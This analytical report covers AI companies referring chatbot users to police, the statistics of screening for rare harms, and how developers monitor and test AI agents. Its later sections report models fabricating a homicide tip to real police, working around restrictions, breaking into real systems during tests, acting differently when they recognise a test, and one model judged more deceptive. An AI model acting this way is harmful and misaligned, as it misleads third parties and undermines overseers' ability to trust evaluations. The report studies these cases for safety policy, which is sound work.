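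According to *韩国男子与Claude聊天扬言炸Anthropic公司，惊动FBI* (2026), a report by China's Global Times (环球时报), a South Korean man in his 40s told Claude on 24 November that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters and send explosives by courier. Anthropic passed his message and user information to the FBI, which contacted the Korean police. They traced him through his internet address and went to his home on 2 December with a tactical unit standing by. New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the police found nothing dangerous and closed the case. He had apparently been joking because he was frustrated with Claude's answers.

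Some reports add an Israeli case to this list, but the evidence that it involved Anthropic is weak. Police arrested a 41-year-old man in November after he told a chatbot that he might kill his wife. Khan (2026), in *Is Steven Spielberg's 'Minority Report' Becoming Reality?*, attributes the alert to Claude. Rhein-Zeitung's *Mordplan mit ChatGPT geteilt* (2026) reports that the police named ChatGPT. The police said only that the alert came from an "international structure", which IsraelInfo's *Житель Кацрина обсуждал с ChatGPT убийство жены и был арестован* takes to mean OpenAI.

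This alert has the best outside support of the four, whoever sent it. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli man indicted after asking AI chatbot how to kill wife* reports that the man's wife told investigators he had directly threatened to murder her. Police seized a gun he owned legally, and prosecutors charged him with two counts of making threats.

| Case | Time from message to action | Known outcome |
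|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Over three days until Anthropic told the police | No arrest by 4 September |
| Florida | A few days until the arrest | Felony charge |
| Israel | Unknown | Two charges of making threats |
| South Korea | Eight days until the police visit | Nothing found, case closed |

If the Korean threat had been real, eight days would have been plenty of time to post a parcel. The delay may have been mostly between the two countries' police, since Anthropic acted at once, according to the Global Times report. In San Francisco, a weekend passed before Anthropic made the call.

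Anthropic's public policy is that it may share user information if it believes this is necessary to prevent death or serious physical injury. Brinsa objects that the company's policies leave out who decides, how quickly, by what standard, and what happens to conversations that do not meet that standard. Brinsa does not, however, think the company should have stayed quiet in San Francisco or Florida.

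### False alarms among hundreds of millions of users

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. Spending five minutes on each person would take about 2,500 full-time reviewers, which helps explain why most of these users get an automatic message.

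Violent attacks are far rarer, so the problem of rare outcomes is extreme when companies flag users for violence. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, of whom 500 will commit a serious attack within a year. The software flags 80% of the attackers and only 0.1% of everyone else. Human reviewers then report 80% of the flagged attackers and a small share of the other flagged users.

| Stage | Future attackers | Other people | Positive predictive value |
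|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by software | 400 | 500,000 | 0.08% |
| Reported, if reviewers pass on 1% of false flags | 320 | 5,000 | 6% |
| Reported, if reviewers pass on 0.1% of false flags | 320 | 500 | 39% |

These numbers are invented and optimistic, because many attackers will never mention their plans to a chatbot. The results depend heavily on the reviewers, who have to tell a plan from a joke or a diary entry using little more than the text. In this example, the reviewers also dismiss 80 real attackers, each of whom could carry out an attack like the one in Tumbler Ridge.

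Calling the police can be worthwhile even when the positive predictive value is low. Suppose a visit costs $2,000, counting officers' time and the distress it causes, and visits prevent half of the attacks that the people visited would have committed. If each attack does $10 million of harm, visits are worthwhile when more than 0.04% of the people visited are future attackers. On these figures, the police should visit all 500,000 people the software flagged, without human review.

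Few people would accept that conclusion, and the calculation has two gaps. No police force could make half a million extra visits without neglecting other work. More importantly, the assumption that a visit prevents half the attacks is a guess, and the four cases above provide almost no evidence for checking it.

### Whether the response lowers the harm

The closest thing to a trial of a crisis message took place on Koko, a peer-support app. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) used software to identify posts by people in crisis. All these users got referrals to crisis services, but only 22% said they were very likely to use them. The most common reasons for being less likely to use them were that users just wanted to chat or that their thoughts were too intense.

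A random group also got a short automated exchange about what was putting them off using a crisis service, with replies to the reasons they gave. Among people who answered a follow-up a few hours later, those in this group were 23% more likely to have used a crisis service. But only 41% of participants answered, and the trial did not measure suicide attempts. Both groups got the ordinary hotline message, so the trial can't show whether that message helps on its own.

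There is a reasonable case for showing a hotline message without proof that it works, because it costs almost nothing and seems unlikely to do much harm. But the skills training in the Suicide Prevention Outreach Trial also seemed harmless, and patients offered it harmed themselves more often.

The companies have put more effort into improving what the chatbot writes. OpenAI tested a new version of GPT-5 on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and 91% of its replies met the company's standards, compared with 77% for the previous version. In Anthropic's tests with longer conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 86% of the time, compared with 56% for an earlier model. Better replies reach everyone, including people the software would never flag, which is the advantage of Rose's population strategy. But both companies graded the replies and did not follow up the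 people who might receive them.

A ban is less promising. The user loses one tool and learns that someone has noticed, but can open another account, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did. Blocking an answer about weapons has a more direct effect because the person may need that information, though it achieves little if another chatbot will supply the same answer.

Sending the police to a suicidal user could make things worse. In *A Danger to Self and Others*, Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025) compared patients in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who happened to be evaluated for involuntary hospitalisation by stricter or more lenient doctors. Among patients whom some doctors would hospitalise and others might not, hospitalisation nearly doubled the risk of dying by suicide or overdose in the next three months. The study does not measure the effect of a police welfare check, which may not end in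 hospitalisation, but it supports OpenAI's caution about reporting users who may harm only themselves.

### Who would have acted anyway

A referral prevents harm only if the person would otherwise have acted and nobody else would have stopped them. The Korean man apparently had no explosives and no plan, so the visit to his home probably prevented nothing, but this was clear only after the police had searched it.

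An arrest makes the question harder to answer. If the Florida woman never attacks anyone, that could be because Anthropic prevented a shooting or because she was only writing in what she thought of as a diary. The Israeli man's wife already knew that he had threatened her, but the police apparently did not, so the alert gave them a reason to use their power to take his gun away.

Researchers could use a regression discontinuity study, like the one in Wisconsin, to roughly estimate the effect of referral at a company's threshold. They would need far more referrals than the handful newspapers have reported, and access to records that only the companies and the police hold.

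### Moving elsewhere or saying less

People who fear being reported can switch to another chatbot. Wilkins points out that they have near-endless options, and some models run on a user's own computer, where no company can read the conversation. Someone seriously planning an attack has the strongest reason to switch. The monitoring software would then increasingly flag people who were joking, careless or unaware that they were being monitored.

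Users may stop telling the chatbot about suicidal thoughts. The soldiers and pilots who hid symptoms did so to protect their careers, and chatbot users may fear that someone will call a parent or send the police. If talking to a chatbot helps people, or lets it direct them to a crisis line, those who stay silent lose that help. But if the conversations make some users worse, as the Raine family alleges, driving those users away could do good. The earlier calculation about clients who leave a counselling service assumes that the service helps, which is less certain for chatbots.

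Police also read chatbot conversations without any referral from the company. The Global Times report cites a Washington Post count of at least 12 American criminal or civil cases in two years that used chatbot conversations as evidence. Even if a company never reported anyone, its users' conversations would not be private.

Surveys of school students give some idea of how people respond to monitoring. In 2021 the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, surveyed students whose schools monitored their online activity. About six in ten agreed that they did not share their true thoughts or ideas online because someone might be watching. The survey did not show whether the students who kept quiet needed help.

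### Software that monitors pupils

Many American schools pay companies such as Gaggle to scan pupils' emails, documents and chats for signs of suicide or violence. Schools therefore have several years' experience of flagging what young people write. They also have advantages over an AI company, because staff know the pupil and can talk to them the same day.

Gaggle sent the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. According to records the Associated Press obtained in 2025, officials judged almost two thirds of the alerts to be non-issues, including over 200 set off by homework. About a third were therefore useful, a far higher rate than in the example of future attackers. But officials counted any alert that deserved a response, and most of those pupils were probably not about to hurt anyone.

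The responses to alerts were sometimes severe. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations. In Tennessee, police arrested a 13-year-old girl over a joke that the software had flagged, and she spent the night in jail. Some of the Florida hospitalisations may have saved lives, but without a comparison group nobody can tell how many.

RAND, an American research institute, reviewed these systems in 2023 and interviewed people who used them. Some school staff described pupils they believed an alert had saved, but RAND found very little evidence on whether the software reduces suicide.

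### The case for reporting more, and for reporting less

People who want AI companies to report more users to the police can point to the eight deaths in Tumbler Ridge and argue that an unnecessary police visit does little harm by comparison. OpenAI's staff had read the user's conversations and thought them serious enough to close the account. It is hard to explain to a victim's family why the company considered the user dangerous enough to ban but not to report to the police. British Columbia is making that argument in its lawsuit.

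The threats are sometimes real. Brinsa cites reports that, days after the August messages, guards stopped a man in Anthropic's lobby who said that someone would kill one of its executives. In the San Francisco and South Korea cases, Anthropic was in the awkward position of judging whether threats against itself were credible. Most companies would call the police about a threat to their own staff, so these two cases are weak evidence of how Anthropic treats threats to other people.

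Opponents of more reporting worry that a tactical unit might be sent to the home of a man who only lost his temper with a chatbot, and that an officer might mistake his phone for a weapon. The reviewer who decides whether to report him may be in another country and know nothing about him beyond the text of the chat. Users have no published standard they can cite to challenge the decision.

OpenAI gave similar reasons for its original threshold, saying that it had to weigh privacy against safety and that reporting people too readily can also do harm. Its later rule change suggests that it now thinks the threshold was too high. A lawsuit over a missed attacker is also far more likely to make headlines than a complaint about an unnecessary police visit, so companies have an incentive to report more whether or not reporting works.

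Better data would help resolve some of this disagreement. The OpenAI and Anthropic documents described above estimate how common risky conversations are and grade the chatbots' replies, but do not report what happened to the users afterwards. From July 2027, a California law, SB 243, will require companies that run companion chatbots to report each year how many crisis service referrals they sent to users, but this count will not measure how many people the referrals helped.

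AI companies could run larger trials than any hospital. A trial would need about 27,000 flagged people to detect a fall in suicides among the Swedish self-harm patients, and at the rate OpenAI estimates, that many of its users show signs of suicidal planning every four hours. A chatbot company would find it much harder to learn who later attempted suicide, because it has no access to medical records and would need users' consent to link them. But it could randomise the wording of its crisis message and, as Koko did, ask people a few hours later whether they had contacted anyone.

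## Risk scores for AI agents and tests for dangerous capabilities

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks using tools such as a web browser. It can do harm that nobody asked for, so AI companies run software that flags suspicious actions. They also test whole models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and a bad enough result should lead them to add safeguards or wait. A company has far more control over a model than a hospital has over a patient, but its response can still come too late or address the wrong risk.

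### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about a real unsolved murder. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model made up example tasks on random web pages and carried them out. One page described the killing and had a form for witnesses. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, and submitted the form without a name or contact details. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the page did not describe the killer.

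Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. The company thinks the model was only producing example content, not trying to mislead anyone, but the police would have had no way of knowing that.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | The model submits the tip, and the email about it goes to spam | 0 |
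| 28 September | Anthropic finds the tip in its test logs and stops the test | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| 8 October | The police meet Anthropic and find the tip in their records | 82 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes a report and announces that it has suspended live internet access for internal evaluations | 83 |

Most of these dates come from Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). In its own report, Anthropic says it told the police on 8 October.

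Detection was the slowest step, taking 72 of the 81 days before the police knew. Anthropic had begun reviewing old test records in July, starting with its cybersecurity tests and leaving the tests it considered lower-risk until last. That order was reasonable, because its models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. But Anthropic ranked types of test instead of individual runs, so a fake witness statement was left until last along with thousands of harmless web tasks.

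Anthropic then took nine days to tell the police. It says it told them as soon as its technical review was complete, but it had known enough on the first day to stop the test. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic could easily have phoned them on 28 September and corrected the details later.

The delay did no known harm, because the email stayed in a spam folder and no detective saw it. If the tip had reached investigators, they could have spent more than two months looking for a witness who did not exist.

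### What the internet suspension can fix

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the false tip among several cases in which models misused forms, exploited software flaws or worked around restrictions on data and tools. The company says the cases had minimal impact. It will keep its internal evaluations off the live internet until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Until then, a model in one of these evaluations can't send a false tip to a real police force.

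The suspension does not make the model less likely to submit a form it shouldn't, or help Anthropic find mistakes its models have already made, which was the slow step in this case. It also does not cover customers, who connect the same models to the live web, or Anthropic's staff, whose everyday use of Claude produced some of the other cases.

Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to "persistence", where a model that can't complete a task as given works around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that the company is changing its training to make this less likely.

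The suspension also means fewer live tests, which gives Anthropic fewer chances to see a rare mistake before its customers do. Park's *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's report, explains that searching for obscure information is hard to simulate offline, and that companies run public web-search tests on the live internet so that they can compare results.

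Faster monitoring would address the delay more directly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that watches for models that try to escape a test environment, probe it aggressively or unexpectedly get internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. That cuts the time between a flag and a response from weeks to almost nothing. But the Philadelphia test was meant to have internet access, and the model was not trying to escape, so software that looked only for these signs would probably have missed the tip.

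Anthropic has since built tools that blocked every case from its October report in its own tests. Those tests don't measure how often the tools will miss new cases or stop an agent that is doing nothing wrong.

### Searching millions of runs

Serious misbehaviour by agents is rare, so companies looking for it have the same difficulty as anyone who screens a large population. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* describes Anthropic's search of about 481 million records of model runs for further break-ins. Software first flagged 9.2 million records with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious, which is about one such incident for every 2.3 million flagged records.

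A person spending five minutes on each flagged record would need about 380 years of full-time work to review them all. Having a model read them removes a limit on review time that most hospitals and schools can't avoid, although people still have to decide what to do about serious cases.

A search also can't find anything in records it leaves out. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records in which it believed a model could have had internet access. The search missed a batch in which a model also had access, and that batch contained the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic discovered the gap only in August, while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Scoring the 141,000 records more accurately would not have found that incident.

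False alarms usually do less harm with agents than with people. Suppose ending a test run wastes $1 of computing and prevents any harmful action, which would otherwise do $1,000 of harm on average. By the earlier break-even condition, ending a flagged run is worthwhile even if only one flag in 1,000 is correct. Nobody could justify detaining people on such weak evidence. False alarms cost more outside tests, though, since a customer may lose much more than $1 if an agent stops halfway through paying the staff.

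### Copies of the same model

Every copy of a model has the same trained parameters, so a tendency that appears in one run is likely to appear in others in similar circumstances. Changing the model can therefore reduce the risk in all runs, including those that nobody monitors, whereas a nurse who helps one patient leaves the other patients as they were.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave to Claude Mythos 5. The model had internet access, and the safeguards used in Anthropic's generally released models were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and its actions affected real people and organisations. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate is about 11% to 35%.

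All the copies were the same model doing the same exercise, and chance decided much of what each one did, so it would make little sense to call nine of them dangerous and the other 34 safe. Ending the nine runs would have limited the damage but would not have made the next run any safer.

Suppose a model completes 10 million runs a month and takes a harmful action in 100 of them. Its developer can monitor half of the runs and blocks 80% of the harmful actions in that half.

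| Response | Harmful actions averted per month |
|---|---|
| Ending one run that came to light | 1 |
| Blocking flagged actions in monitored runs | 40 |
| Retraining the model so that it takes half as many harmful actions | 50 |
| Both blocking and retraining | 70 |

This is the advantage of Rose's population strategy, which is far easier to apply to a model than to a country.

Retraining isn't always the right response, and Anthropic acknowledges that training alone is not yet enough. According to Park, the company thinks clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the failures. If the instructions are the problem, the easiest fix is to rewrite them, just as the student who lacked money needed a grant and not a tutor. But users give agents vague instructions every day, so the company can't rely on rewriting alone. Training a model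 to stop sooner could also make it give up on legitimate tasks, and customers value an agent that keeps trying.

When agents share tendencies, one flaw can also cause many similar mistakes. Novaknown reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 visa applications through a US State Department form, 19 of them in August. All were incomplete, and the department processed none.

### Testing a remedy by repeating runs

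Researchers cannot observe the same patient both with and without a phone call, but a company can come much closer to this with an AI agent by restarting it many times from the same point and changing one thing in half of the runs. Individual runs still vary by chance, so the company has to compare how often an outcome occurs in each half, but the two halves need not differ in any other way.

Anthropic did something similar after the four break-ins. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the real internet. To test whether their mistaken belief that they were in a simulation explained their behaviour, Anthropic edited one record to include stronger signs that the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking them, although it acknowledged that real harm was more likely. The mistaken belief therefore did not fully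 explain its behaviour, at least in that case.

Such experiments can be small when misbehaviour is common. In the UK exercise, the rate of unsanctioned actions was 21%. Researchers would need about 170 runs with the remedy and 170 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 10%. Anthropic already runs each evaluation task hundreds or thousands of times. By contrast, a trial of a service for the Swedish self-harm patients would need about 27,000 people and months of follow-up.

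Rare behaviour is harder to study. Detecting a fall in its rate from 1 in 100,000 runs to 1 in 200,000 would take about 4.7 million runs in each group. Researchers can reduce this number by starting from situations in which the model has already gone wrong, but the result then applies only to similar situations. They also have to run the experiment where a mistake can't affect a real police force or business, which makes it less realistic.

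### When a model recognises a test

Models, like staff, may behave differently while researchers are watching. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's safety documentation for Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that later sent the false tip. In its responses, the model often identified the company's extreme test scenarios as tests. Anthropic chose not to report the full results because it did not trust them to represent what the model would do in a real situation.

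An example shows how much this can distort a measured rate. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of runs when it does not recognise a test, and in 0.5% when it does. If it recognises 80% of tests, its measured rate is

0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 2% = 0.8%

Suppose an AI model's rate of misbehaviour is 0.8% in tests and 2% in ordinary use. The company then retrains the model, and the only effect is that it recognises every test. The measured rate falls to 0.5%, so the retraining seems to have prevented more than a third of the misbehaviour, although users are no safer.

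A company can reduce this problem by making tests more realistic and checking records of ordinary use. But these checks are also becoming less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

### Capability thresholds and a biology trial

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in an AI model at which a developer has committed to add safeguards or stop. Developers usually have to judge the danger before a model causes a disaster, so they infer it from tests of what the model can do. This inference can fail because harm also depends on someone using the ability and succeeding, just as a better outcome depends on more than a risk score.

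Biological weapons are the clearest example. Models do well on written biology tests, which might suggest they could help a beginner do dangerous laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested part of this idea. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to do biology tasks in a real laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025.

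| Result | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core set of tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. Information from the models evidently did not make most beginners competent at laboratory work, which also requires manual skill, practice and the ability to notice when something has gone wrong.

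The trial does not rule out that the models gave useful help. Only about nine people completed the core tasks, so the result is compatible with AI nearly tripling the success rate or cutting it by more than three quarters. Participants with AI did better at growing cells, and the difference came close to statistical significance. The trial didn't test people with scientific training, who might get more out of a model's advice, and AI models have improved a great deal since mid-2025.

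When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it introduced blocks on answers about weapons, as well as protections against theft of the model, although it had not determined whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. The blocks affected only a narrow set of questions.

The break-even condition supports this caution. Suppose safeguards cost $50 million a year, including the inconvenience to legitimate scientists, and prevent half of the attacks that a model would otherwise make possible. If an attack would do $1 trillion of harm, the safeguards are worthwhile if the yearly chance of such an attack without them is above 0.01%. A trial with 153 people could not rule out a risk that small.

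The same calculation can justify almost any safeguard if the harm is large enough, so the estimate of how much of that harm the safeguard prevents is crucial. Blocking a model's answers may prevent far fewer than half of the attacks if other companies' models give the same answers.

### The model OpenAI did not release

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. These tests measured behaviour rather than a dangerous ability, but they triggered a decision in the same way as tests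 for dangerous capabilities.

OpenAI's response matched the risk well. The tests suggested that the model would behave badly when people used it, so the company kept it from the public. This protects customers, but it doesn't prevent harm the model might do inside OpenAI if staff continue to use it there.

The benefit of shelving a model also depends on what customers use instead. If they stay with an older model that deceives them less often, the benefit is the difference in how often the two models deceive them. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). Shelving its predecessor gave people a safer model only if GPT-6.2 Astra behaves more safely in use than the predecessor would have.

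Better test results alone would not settle that question. If a developer makes ten equally risky versions of a model and releases the one with the best results, that version will probably behave worse in use than it did in the tests, because its results were partly due to luck. This effect is called regression to the mean. Testing the chosen version again on new tasks would give a fairer estimate of its risk.

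In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. If so, the tests are changing what the company does, unlike the Welsh PRISM scores, which did not change what most general practices did.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI progress

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up the development of its successors. Models could then gain new abilities before anyone has learned to control them. The threshold applies if the company observes such a speed-up or expects one.

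Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold. It said it based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

Five days earlier, METR had published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. With access to internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with research. In a separate review, METR said Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

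If Anthropic is right, the threshold gave an early warning, and the company still has time to prepare. But METR's estimate suggests that at least part of the change had already happened, and an early warning is useful only if the safeguards are ready before the danger is present.

The filing itself was not proportionate to the risk, because it did not slow research or protect anything. But investors and governments learned from it that the company considered the threshold met, and they could use that information to press for stronger measures.

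### A six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks and would use the time to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, so it is better judged as a precaution than as a consequence of the threshold.

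In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, used a model to estimate that a six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days.

Delaying a training run can delay new capabilities by much less time. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research during its six-week delay, so its staff can find improvements that make the next model better. Other companies are still training models. Delaying one training run at one company is therefore a poor response to the risk if the aim is to give society more time.

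But Anthropic gave security and alignment as its reasons, and a forecast of when dangerous capabilities will arrive leaves out most of the benefit of working on them. Suppose the extra time lets engineers reduce the chance that someone steals the next model from 5% to 4%. The capabilities would arrive on the same date, so the forecast would not change, although preventing a theft could be worth far more than three days.

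The delay deserves credit only for security improvements that Anthropic would not otherwise have finished before the model was ready. Anthropic could help outsiders judge this by publishing what it planned to finish during the six weeks and what it did finish. Independent testers could also try to break into its systems before and after the delay, which would measure security more directly than a list of completed projects.

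Anthropic can also argue that its delay is a step towards a wider slowdown. It had already paused some training and cybersecurity evaluations after its models took unauthorised actions earlier in the year, and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that it called again for broader pacing of AI development. Its example could slow development by much more than 3 days if it persuaded other leading companies to wait, but if they used the time to catch up, the delay might weaken the influence of a company that was willing to wait.

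Two of Amodei's other measures address particular risks more directly. To limit misuse by customers, Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. The wait targets the process covered by Anthropic's threshold for faster progress, in which each model helps build the next. Its effect is uncertain, because 14 days may be short compared with the time between models, and researchers can keep using the previous model. Anthropic could estimate the effect by comparing how quickly similar research projects advance during and after the wait.
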